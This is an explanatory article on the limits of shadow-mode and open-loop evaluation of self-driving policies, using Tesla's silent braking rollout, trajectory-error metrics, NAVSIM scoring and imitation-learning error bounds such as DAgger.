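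Developers can stage hazards instead of waiting for crashes. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) reports 148 tests on five cars over four calendar years. The testers drove at foam cars and other stationary targets at 35 to 80 miles an hour, by day and night. Repeating such tests can measure the detection rate precisely, but only for the targets and conditions staged.

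The silent log does not show the harm that false stops would cause. In the example, the car never braked during the 150 false alarms, so no driver behind had to react. Electrek's *Tesla adds ‘calibration period’ for vehicles with new ‘Autopilot 2.5 hardware’* argues that a false stop can be just as dangerous as a missed one. Even if the system would have prevented all four crashes it detected, it would do more harm than good if more than 4 in 150 false stops, about 2.7%, caused a crash of similar severity. The true share might be 0.1% or 5%, and more silent driving would not help determine it.

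### Tesla's silent braking period

Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 2016) describes a plan to test radar-based braking silently in cars that already had radar. It explains that a discarded metal soda can may look like a large obstacle on radar, and a sign above a rise in the road can seem to be in the car's path. Each car would at first only record such objects, then "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action" and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a list of places where the radar signal was harmless.

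Labeling an object harmless because a car passed it safely is sensible for an overhead sign, which stays overhead whatever the car does. It would work badly for a pedestrian who stepped back just in time, because passing her safely doesn't show that there was no hazard.

A month later Tesla introduced cars with new cameras and computers. In an announcement reprinted by The Auto Channel (2016), it said these cars would "temporarily lack" several features of the older ones, including automatic emergency braking. Tesla would first calibrate the system over "millions of miles of real-world driving" and switch the features on once it had "robustly validated" them. On 8 January 2017 Elon Musk wrote that the new Autopilot functions would soon "switch from shadow to active mode" beyond an initial 1,000 cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla aims for worldwide rollout of ‘Enhanced Autopilot’* (2017).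 Eight days later he said the software was downloading to all the new cars in "non-actuating mode to assess reliability", according to Engadget's *Autopilot update rolls out to all Teslas with HW2 hardware* (2017). Musk did not mention emergency braking in either message.

Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model S loses top ratings spot* says the magazine bought a Model S in December 2016 on the assurance that emergency braking would work by the end of the year. Tesla did not switch it on until late April 2017, by which time some owners had driven without it for six months. At first it worked only up to 28 miles an hour, compared with 90 in the older cars, according to Carey's (2017) Reuters report, *Tesla must complete brake fix to regain top safety rating*. It became fully operational that summer.

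Tesla described silent braking most clearly for a later group of cars, built from late July 2017 with slightly different hardware. A spokeswoman said that while the company validated that hardware, emergency braking would be in shadow mode and would "register how the feature would perform if it were activated, without taking any action". The statement, quoted in Consumer Reports' *Tesla turns off AEB in some models*, calls such a period "standard Tesla protocol", so the late-2016 cars probably went through one too. Electrek attributed their six-month wait to the need for validation in shadow mode. But Consumer Reports also says that Tesla had to rewrite the software for the new hardware, so silent testing may account for only part of the wait. None of these statements includes a count of false alarms or missed hazards.

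A brake prevents no crashes while it runs silently. In the invented example, a second 100 million km of silent running would allow up to four more preventable crashes and raise the number of cases used to estimate the detection rate from five to about ten. Tesla told Consumer Reports that releasing features before they were ready would be "morally wrong", while the magazine pointed out that the brake was already standard on far cheaper cars.

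Tesla's 2016 plan included a stage between shadow mode and full braking. Once false alarms looked rare, the cars would start to brake gently, using more force the more certain the system was of a collision, up to full force at about 99.99% certainty. The 28 mph limit on automatic braking in April 2017 may also have been meant to reduce the harm from false alarms, since a false stop at low speed is less likely to hurt anyone. Once the cars were braking, Tesla could also begin to see how the drivers behind them reacted.

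## Disagreement with the operator as a measure of the policy

A reviewer can judge a silent braking decision by checking whether the road ahead was empty, but most driving decisions have no such check. A recording shows what the operator did, but not the correct speed for a wet bend or the correct moment to change lanes. Developers therefore often take the operator's action as the standard and treat disagreement as error.

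Researchers have been testing whether a policy that almost never disagrees with good drivers is ready to drive since at least 2018, mostly by scoring policies on recordings and then letting the same policies drive in a simulator. Scoring on recordings is log replay, not shadow mode, but both are open-loop, so the score means the same thing.

### Measuring the distance between two paths

The comparator described earlier checks one command at a time, such as an acceleration. Many policies instead compute a path, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. The usual measure for these is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the one the car actually drove:

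ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ‖

Here *ŷ*ₜ is the position the policy planned for time step *t*, *y*ₜ is where the car was at that step, and *T* is the number of steps. A developer can record a disagreement whenever the error exceeds a threshold, or average the error over a whole log to score the policy.

Take the motorway driver who held 100 km/h while the silent policy computed a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds, the planned position is ½ × 1.5 × *t*² metres behind the real one. That is 0.75 metres after one second, 3 metres after two and 6.75 metres after three, so

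ADE = (0.75 + 3 + 6.75) / 3 = 3.5 metres

The last gap alone, 6.75 metres, is the final displacement error.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the plan reaches. Over the first second, the same plan differs from the driver's path by only 0.75 metres. Two published errors are comparable only if they cover the same period and are averaged the same way. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a driving benchmark, found that earlier papers had calculated their scores inconsistently and so made unfair comparisons.

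### Who was right?

Distance from the driver's path measures the policy's error only if the driver was right. There are four possible cases:

| Policy | Driver | What the comparison registers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Usually nothing, but a false alarm if they choose different acceptable actions |
| Wrong | Right | A real fault, if the difference exceeds the threshold |
| Right | Wrong | A disagreement that looks like a fault in the policy |
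| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing, if they make the same mistake |

The comparison works as intended when the policy is wrong and the driver is right, but it can miss small differences that matter. A path half a metre closer to a cyclist than the driver's has a displacement error of half a metre, which is below many thresholds. When the driver is wrong, as in the earlier example of the speeding motorist, the policy's better decision counts against it. If an engineer adds that clip to the training set with the driver's action as the label, the policy learns to speed.

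Shared errors are the worst case, because they leave no trace. Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. Let *P* be the number the policy gets wrong, *O* the number the operator gets wrong and *B* the number both get wrong. The number of disagreements is then

*D* = *P* + *O* − 2*B*

Suppose the driver and the policy each get 100 of the same 10,000 decisions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one decision, which gives 198 disagreements. But a policy that learned from drivers may well have picked up their habits. If it shares 90 of its 100 mistakes with the driver, the log contains only 20 disagreements, about 90% fewer, even though the policy makes just as many mistakes.

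For example, a policy might learn from thousands of recordings to roll slowly through stop signs. If it ran silently in the car of a driver who does the same, it would appear faultless at every junction.

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, has a similar gap. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the second version of its scoring doesn't penalise a policy for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it too. This is presumably meant to excuse violations that no driver could have avoided, but it also excuses a policy that shares the human driver's bad habits.

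### Acceptable alternatives and averages

Drivers often have several good options, but displacement error compares a policy only with the one the driver took. For example, a driver might pass two metres to the left of a ladder lying in the middle of a wide, empty road. A policy that would have passed two metres to the right of the ladder is four metres from her path at that point. A policy that would have driven straight over it is only two metres from her path, so it gets the better score.

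*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) gives a less contrived example. One planner chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road throughout the simulation, but got a low score for agreement. Another planned a path along the human's lane and scored well, but when it had to drive, its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

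One remedy is to let the model propose several paths and score only the closest:

minADE = minₖ (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*ŷ*ₜᵏ − *y*ₜ‖

where *k* numbers the proposals. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a report from the driverless-car company Waymo, use this measure with 12 proposed paths. It is a sensible way to test whether a model knows the options. However, a car can follow only one path, and minADE ignores which one the policy would have picked.

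Averaging over a long drive can also hide short, dangerous errors. Suppose a system compares steering angles ten times a second for ten minutes, which makes 6,000 comparisons. A policy that is off by 0.1 degrees every time has an average error of 0.1 degrees, and nobody in the car would notice if it were steering. The average is the same for a policy that is perfect except for three seconds in which it is off by 20 degrees, though that policy would probably have steered the car off the road.

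In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained networks to steer a simulated car and found two with similar prediction errors and similar plots of steering over time. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

Scoring difficult moments separately helps expose such faults. Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks on real dashboard videos, where each network predicted whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The best and worst networks were about five percentage points apart overall (83.3% and 78.0%), but 18 points apart in turns (50.7% and 32.4%).

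### What the car's speed gives away

A car can't change its motion quickly, so its current speed and direction predict well where it will be in two seconds. A policy can therefore agree closely with the driver without using its cameras.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple network in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. They used nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes that was then the standard test for such policies. Their network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds from 21 numbers describing its recent path, speed, acceleration and intended direction, without any camera or lidar input.

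Its average displacement error was 0.29 metres. VAD-Base, the best camera-based system in the comparison, had an error of 0.37 metres. The individual inputs made a large difference:

| What the network received | Average error |
|---|---|
| Recent path | 0.97 m |
| Recent path and acceleration | 0.49 m |
| Recent path, acceleration and speed | 0.35 m |
| All of these and the intended direction | 0.29 m |

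The intended direction also revealed part of the answer, because it was based on the car's recorded movement. It was set to "turn left" or "turn right" if the car moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds.

The blind network also did nearly as well on collisions. Its planned paths hit something in 0.19% of samples, against 0.14% for VAD-Base, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Differences this small mean little because the standard calculation divided the road into half-metre squares, coarse enough to make about 2% of the human drivers' own paths look like collisions. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

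Soon afterwards, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much the camera-based systems themselves depended on speed. It found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, and that continuing straight at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 metres. With blank images, VAD-Base could not detect any objects, yet its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With the images restored and the speed reading halved, its error rose to 3.19 metres.

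Li and colleagues also counted how often the planned paths crossed the edge of the road. This measure distinguished the systems better, with the blind network crossing in 2.93% of cases, against 1.59% for UniAD, another camera-based system. But a planner can satisfy a single extra rule like this without driving usefully. When the researchers set VAD-Base's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its rate fell to 1.23%, lower than that of any properly working system they tested.

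The same leak exists in shadow mode. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the car slows, and a fraction of a second later the silent policy receives the lower speed as an input. It can then predict further slowing, and so agree with the driver, even if it never detected the pedestrian. If the policy were driving, nobody would have braked first. The blank-image experiment can test for this leak. If agreement on recorded drives hardly falls when the images are blank, the policy is matching the driver mostly without using the images.

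In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate a skilled automatic driver in a simulated town. In the training data, a stationary car was almost always still stationary a moment later, usually because of a red light. Some networks learned to link low speed with staying put, and when they controlled the car, they had trouble starting again after a stop.

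Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. They attributed a failed trip to it when the car had not used the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. Among networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of data. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image made it depend less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

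Shadow mode would barely register this fault. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for a minute and then pulls away. The policy agrees with her for the whole minute, disagrees for perhaps two seconds as she sets off, and agrees again once the speed reading shows that the car is moving. It matches her about 97% of the time, even though it would have stayed at the light if it had been in control.

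### Comparing agreement with actual driving

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues measured how well agreement predicts driving performance by scoring 45 networks on both. The networks differed in size, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of simulated driving. To test driving performance, they had each network steer a car on 25 trips in a town that was not in its training data, while an expert program controlled the speed.

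Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between steering error and successful trips was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was with the usual setup of a single forward camera and squared error averaged over the recording. Using absolute error raised the correlation to 0.61. Reducing each prediction to left, straight or right and counting the wrong ones raised it to 0.65.

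Adding test images from two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to either side, helped even more, raising the correlation to 0.77 without any change to the error measure. These images resemble the views from a car that has drifted off course, which a log of good driving rarely contains. The researchers also expected that adding up errors over several moments would help, since a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than a slight wobble, but it didn't.

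Dauner and colleagues found a sharper conflict. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Each planner got one score for matching the human's path over eight seconds and another for driving the car itself for 15 seconds, based on collisions, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Matching the human | Driving among reacting vehicles |
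|---|---|---|
| Human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 77 |

PDM-Open matched the human better than any other planner but drove poorly. It is a small network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, but no information about other vehicles. The planner that matched the human worst, the Intelligent Driver Model, drove better than all the purely learned planners. It is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The simulated traffic used the same formula, which might have favoured this planner, but it also scored 76 to PDM-Open's 50 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

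A policy can agree perfectly with the human driver and still drive imperfectly. Even the human's own recorded path scored only 80 once other vehicles could react, probably because a recording cannot adjust when those vehicles do something new.

A planner's matching score can rise without any improvement in its driving. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and adds a learned correction to the rest. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the correction never affects the car. The correction raised the matching score from 42 to 84 and left the driving score at 92. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which rewarded both scores.

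### Scoring a path by rules

If the trouble comes from treating the driver as the only right answer, a better score can judge the planned path directly. NAVSIM does this. It moves a simulated car along the policy's plan for four seconds while everyone else follows their recorded movements, and calculates

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 2 *C* + 5 *EP*) / 12

*NC* is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure makes the whole score 0. The other terms reward a safe time to collision (*TTC*), comfort (*C*) and progress along the route (*EP*). A safe, smooth path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92, whichever side of the ladder it passes.

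NAVSIM also removes easy scenes. On unfiltered data, a car that just kept its speed and heading scored 79%, and human drivers scored 91%. After the filter removed scenes that this simple method could handle and scenes with faulty labels, the method scored 22% and the humans 95%. A developer can filter a shadow log in the same way, so that hours of steady motorway driving don't hide the policy's behaviour at junctions.

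The NAVSIM researchers checked the new rule-based score on 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. For every type of planner, it tracked closed-loop driving better than the displacement score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also scores the policy from artificial views close to the planned route, and reports a strong correlation with closed-loop results. But *LaWanle* (2026) points out that NAVSIM's second version prepares those views in advance near the human driver's path, so a policy still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

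Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for newer systems in 2026. For seven systems, they report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score in the CARLA simulator. A perfect measure would give −1, since a lower error should mean better driving. But the seven pairs of scores in the paper give a correlation of about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. With so few systems, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so this result can't rule out a moderate relationship.

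The NAVSIM score correlated much better, at 0.90 across eight systems. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA, where it lost points for driving too slowly. It had the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping safe gaps.

Progress was the best single predictor of the CARLA score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. That doesn't mean progress matters more than safety, because all eight systems had similar collision-avoidance scores, between 97.8 and 99.5, and CARLA's own rules penalize slow driving. Wang and colleagues also note that the same system's CARLA score can vary by about five points between runs, and that the eight systems differ in sensors and training data as well as in how they plan.

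### When agreement does predict driving

The best evidence for displacement error as a measure comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues trained one simple type of model at many sizes on nearly half a million hours of driving by human safety drivers. Larger models trained on more data predicted the human's path more accurately. The models then drove in 30-second simulations with a mix of replayed and reacting vehicles, and the number of failures fell in a similarly regular way as training compute grew.

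Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo conclude that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones. They argue that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared systems that differed in design, size and training objective all at once. This is a reasonable explanation for much of the conflict, but the Waymo result has two limits.

Some of the correlation follows from how failure was defined. A simulated drive failed if the policy caused a collision, or if it made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The last two conditions again measure disagreement with the human.

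Waymo also changed only the scale of its models. Other changes to a single design can move the matching score and the driving score in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues cut the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its matching score rose from 38 to 48 and its driving score fell from 77 to 54. When they added two seconds of the car's past motion to the inputs of a version of PDM-Open that lacked the centre line, its matching score rose from 69 to 72 and its driving score fell from 51 to 38.

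A developer who enlarges a model and its training set can take falling disagreement as a rough sign of progress, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two designs or judging a new input. Disagreement can mislead even for the part of a system that forecasts other vehicles' movements. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) combined several forecasters with planners and found that more accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, a forecaster with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full version or better.

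Difficult test scenes reduce the problem but don't remove it. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems on complex scenarios based on real traffic. The blind network from Zhai and colleagues had the largest displacement error and also drove worst, but the ranking of UniAD and VAD by displacement error was not consistent with how well they drove.

*Lao Siji* (2026) notes that the best scores on benchmarks like NAVSIM are now close to human level but still reflect closed-loop ability only weakly. According to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), further training to raise an open-loop score can make a policy give up safety margin for progress. Another cause of this mismatch, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), is that a plan can pass close to all the human's positions and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. The paper's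 method for smoothing such plans won a closed-loop driving competition.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as "auxiliary indicators" that measure how well a model fits recorded driving. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends combining at least one score from real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

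### Choosing which moments to study

Disagreement is much more useful for finding faults than for scoring a policy, because a score has to be accurate over the whole log, while a search only has to find faults more often than chance would.

In the earlier example, the policy gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, so a reviewer who picks decisions at random finds a policy error 1% of the time. If the policy's mistakes are unrelated to the driver's, 99 of the 198 disagreements are policy errors, or half. If the policy shares 90 of its mistakes with the driver, 10 of the 20 disagreements are policy errors, also half. A reviewer who looks only at disagreements therefore finds policy errors at the same rate in both cases, even though disagreement is useless for comparing the two policies.

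Harmless differences in style make the search less efficient. If they add 1,000 disagreements to the first case, only 99 of the 1,198 disagreements are policy errors, or about 8%. That is still eight times the rate from picking at random, and a rule-based score like NAVSIM's could filter out many of the harmless disagreements before a person reviews them.

The search still misses the 90 shared mistakes, which are among the 9,980 decisions on which the policy and the driver agreed. A random sample of 1,000 of those decisions would contain about nine of the mistakes, and reviewers could find them if they don't share the drivers' bad habits.

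## Why the log cannot show what would have happened

A disagreement can lead a reviewer to a fault, but it can't show how the drive would have ended with the policy in control. The argument for this has three premises:

1. At each moment, the log holds the action that the policy proposed and the state that followed the operator's action. (The state means the positions and speeds of the car and everyone around it.)
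2. The policy's safety depends on the states that would have followed its own actions.
3. Where the two actions differ, nobody observed the state that would have followed the policy's action.

So where the actions differ, the log alone can't show whether the policy would have been safe.

In symbols, let *s*ₜ be the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ the policy's action, *b*ₜ the operator's action, and *w*ₜ everything else that affects what happens next, such as other drivers' intentions. The log records

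*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

but the policy's safety depends on *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ). The two are equal if *a*ₜ = *b*ₜ. After a single difference, however, the policy would have been in a different state from the one in the log, so even later agreement concerns situations that it might never have reached.

More careful recording would not help because, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, each real episode happens under exactly one action. Medicine has the same problem, because once a patient has taken a drug, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. The rest of the recording is still useful evidence. If a car pulled out of a side street two seconds after the disagreement, it would probably have pulled out whichever action our car had taken.

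### Braking one second late

A woman is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when she sees an obstacle 75 metres ahead. She brakes at once at 3 m/s², and the car stops after

20² / (2 × 3) = 66.7 metres

with 8.3 metres to spare. The silent policy would have braked equally hard, but one second later. The car would have covered 20 metres in that second, leaving 55, and would have hit the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 55) = √70 ≈ 8.4 m/s

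or about 30 km/h.

| Time | Human driving (logged) | Policy driving (never happened) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 75 m left, 20 m/s | 75 m left, 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 56.5 m left, 17 m/s | 55 m left, 20 m/s |
| 2 s | 41 m left, 14 m/s | 36.5 m left, 17 m/s |
| 3 s | 28.5 m left, 11 m/s | 21 m left, 14 m/s |
| 4 s | 19 m left, 8 m/s | 8.5 m left, 11 m/s |
| 4.9 s | 13 m left, 5.4 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 8.4 m/s |

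The log shows no crash. For one second the human brakes while the policy proposes holding speed. Then the policy also proposes braking at 3 m/s², and the two agree for the remaining 5.7 seconds. When the policy starts proposing to brake, the human has already slowed the car to 17 m/s, and the proposed braking is enough to stop it in time from that speed. Each new frame resets the policy to the human's position and speed, so the log never shows the effect of braking one second late.

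Comparing accelerations also gives a late reaction the same disagreement score whether or not it is dangerous. If the obstacle had been 90 metres away, the policy could have started braking a second late and still stopped with 3.3 metres to spare.

A developer could use the logged distance to the obstacle to do this arithmetic and discover the crash, but only by assuming what the policy would do at 20 m/s with 55 metres left, a situation that isn't in the log. The policy might brake at 3.7 m/s² and stop in time. But if it had agreed with the human only because the speed reading was falling, it might not brake at all and would hit the obstacle at 20 m/s.

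Even this example is easier than most driving, because the obstacle doesn't react and nobody in the car intervenes. On a real drive, the log doesn't show where the shadow policy would have taken the car, how other road users would have responded, or what the people inside would have done.

### Where the car would have gone

Suppose a policy's steering puts the car one centimetre off its line. After ten seconds, the deviation is below a tenth of a millimetre if the policy's later corrections shrink it by 5% every tenth of a second, but 1.3 metres if they enlarge it at the same rate. In shadow mode the human driver keeps the car on its line throughout, so the developer can see the initial one-centimetre error but not whether the policy would have corrected it.

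Policies that learn by copying people often don't correct their own deviations. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested this on robot manipulation tasks by disturbing the motion and checking whether the policy reduced the resulting error. In one setting, only 3 to 88 of the tested moments per task could be confidently classed as stable, while hundreds could not. The paper attributes this to expert demonstrations containing few examples of recovery.

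Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage such errors can do. Say that a policy picks a different action from the expert with probability *ε* in the states the expert visits, and that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. Over *T* steps, the policy's expected total cost *J*(*π*) and the expert's *J*(*π*\*) satisfy

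*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

*T* appears squared because the policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to *T* steps. After a mistake, the policy may reach situations the expert never encountered, which its training did not cover.

For example, a policy that agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time and makes ten decisions a second has *ε* = 0.001 and, over one minute, *T* = 600. In shadow mode it makes 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 mistakes a minute on average, and none of them affects what happens next because the human is driving. If the policy drives, the bound allows up to 600² × 0.001 = 360 mistakes in that minute.

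If any mistake takes the car off the road for good, the car has a 45% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) of leaving the road within a minute, and it spends an average of 149 of the 600 steps off the road. That average is less than half the bound, but about 250 times the number of mistakes in the log.

Real roads are usually more forgiving, and a second bound reflects this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as

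*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake costs at most five bad steps, the policy in the example adds no more than three a minute. However, *ε* here is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Shadow mode measures the error rate in the states that the operator reaches, so a developer can't use it in this formula.

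### What DAgger adds

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the training method Ross and colleagues presented in the same paper, collects the missing states by letting the policy drive. It first trains a policy on the expert's driving. That policy then takes control, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the training set, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can share control, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in situations it can't recover from.

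The researchers tested this in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A human demonstrated the steering, and each lap provided about 1,000 examples. When they trained only on the human's laps, more data didn't reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

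In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's play therefore often got stuck against them. Training with DAgger included those positions, and the policy learned to get out of them.

The data loop described earlier resembles DAgger, since both alternate between running a policy and retraining it. But DAgger records what the expert would do in positions the policy reached, while shadow mode records what the policy would do in positions the operator reached. Like extra laps by the human, another million kilometres of silent driving adds only positions the operator reached. To get DAgger's data on a real road, the developer has to let the policy control the car, and its mistakes can then cause crashes.

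### Does error always grow this fast?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a policy can learn from recordings alone and fall short of the expert by an amount that grows at most in proportion to *T*, rather than quadratically. The result assumes that the training method can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. It also assumes training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it assigned to the expert's action. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learned policies and the expert did not widen on longer tasks.

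Driving may not meet those conditions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that a policy can't match an expert closely enough when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles. The paper proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances would otherwise die out. It also shows ways to avoid this, such as training on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

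Both results concern training, and neither lets a developer calculate from a 99.9% agreement score how fast a particular policy's errors would grow.

### How other road users would have responded

Predicting how the car itself moves is at least a matter of physics, whereas other drivers make their own decisions.

Suppose a silent policy proposes joining a motorway at 18 m/s, 20 metres ahead of a lorry doing 25 m/s, and then accelerating at 1 m/s². The human driver joins behind the lorry instead, so the log shows the lorry holding 25 m/s. If a developer puts the policy's car into this recording, the lorry hits it after four seconds. But if the lorry driver had seen the car, reacted after a second and braked at 2 m/s², the lorry would have come no closer than 7.5 metres.

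The lorry driver might also have changed lanes. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) recorded merges on American highways and modelled both reactions in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish courteous surrounding drivers from rude ones in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*. The log gives little indication of which kind this driver was, because our car never tried to move into the gap.

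Merging drivers also respond to each other's responses. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) had two people drive in linked simulators because the researchers found no earlier controlled study of this two-way interaction. A policy in shadow mode takes no part in the interaction, so the log cannot show how the other driver would have responded to it.

A recording can also make a policy look too safe. If the policy had been driving and had slowed for no good reason, an impatient driver behind might have overtaken into oncoming traffic. The log shows that driver staying behind because the car never slowed.

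Srikanth Thirumalai makes the same criticism of recorded data in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), comparing open-loop replay to "stepping into a video replay" in which the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". A policy in shadow mode has, if anything, even less control, because it cannot move its car through the replay and only receives video from wherever the human drives.

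Thirumalai's statement is compatible with the earlier finding by Waymo's own researchers that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones. That finding was about whether larger versions of one model drive better on average, while Thirumalai is writing about rare events, such as a car cutting across three lanes, in which the result depends on how the drivers react to each other.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, made a similar distinction in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that developers can validate sensing on recorded data but not planning, because a planner's decisions depend on other people's responses. They also imagine a new policy that very occasionally does something so odd that it confuses human drivers and causes an accident. No amount of recorded human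 driving would show how people react to an action that human drivers never take.

### What the people inside would have done

In the braking example, the policy hits the obstacle only if nobody intervenes. A human supervising the policy while it drove might have noticed that the car wasn't slowing enough. If she took over after three seconds, with the car 21 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 14 m/s, she would need to brake at 4.7 m/s². After four seconds she would need 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

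The log shows that she reacted at once, but she was driving. After an hour of watching the policy drive well, she might react much later. She might also wait on purpose, to give the policy a chance to brake. Her reaction time as a driver doesn't show how good a supervisor she would be. Passengers can also change the outcome, for instance by pressing a stop button if the policy's driving frightens them.

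Supervised driving has the opposite gap, because when a safety driver takes over, the log shows what she did next but not what the policy would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover, starting from the real behaviour of the car and the surrounding traffic up to that point. It calls the results "informative, but not definitive".

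A developer using shadow mode has less evidence because the human is in control from the beginning. The policy never drives, so there is no record of how anyone responded to it.

### Brief differences

One objection is that most disagreements between the policy and the human are too short to matter. If they differ for half a second and then agree again, the state the policy would have led to is nearly the same as the logged one, so the logged state is a good substitute.

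Other drivers need about a second to react to a change in the car's behavior, so their logged movements often remain accurate for that long. Zhang and colleagues limit their analysis to roughly this period, in which a developer has to work out only how the car's own position would have changed.

The safety margin determines whether the difference is harmless. In the braking example, the human stops with 8.3 metres to spare. Each second of delay at 20 m/s uses 20 metres, so the policy could brake up to 0.4 seconds late without a crash. After one second, the two cars in the table are only 1.5 metres apart, but the policy's car can no longer stop in time by braking equally hard. A developer should compare each disagreement with the margin available at that moment, not with a fixed number of seconds.

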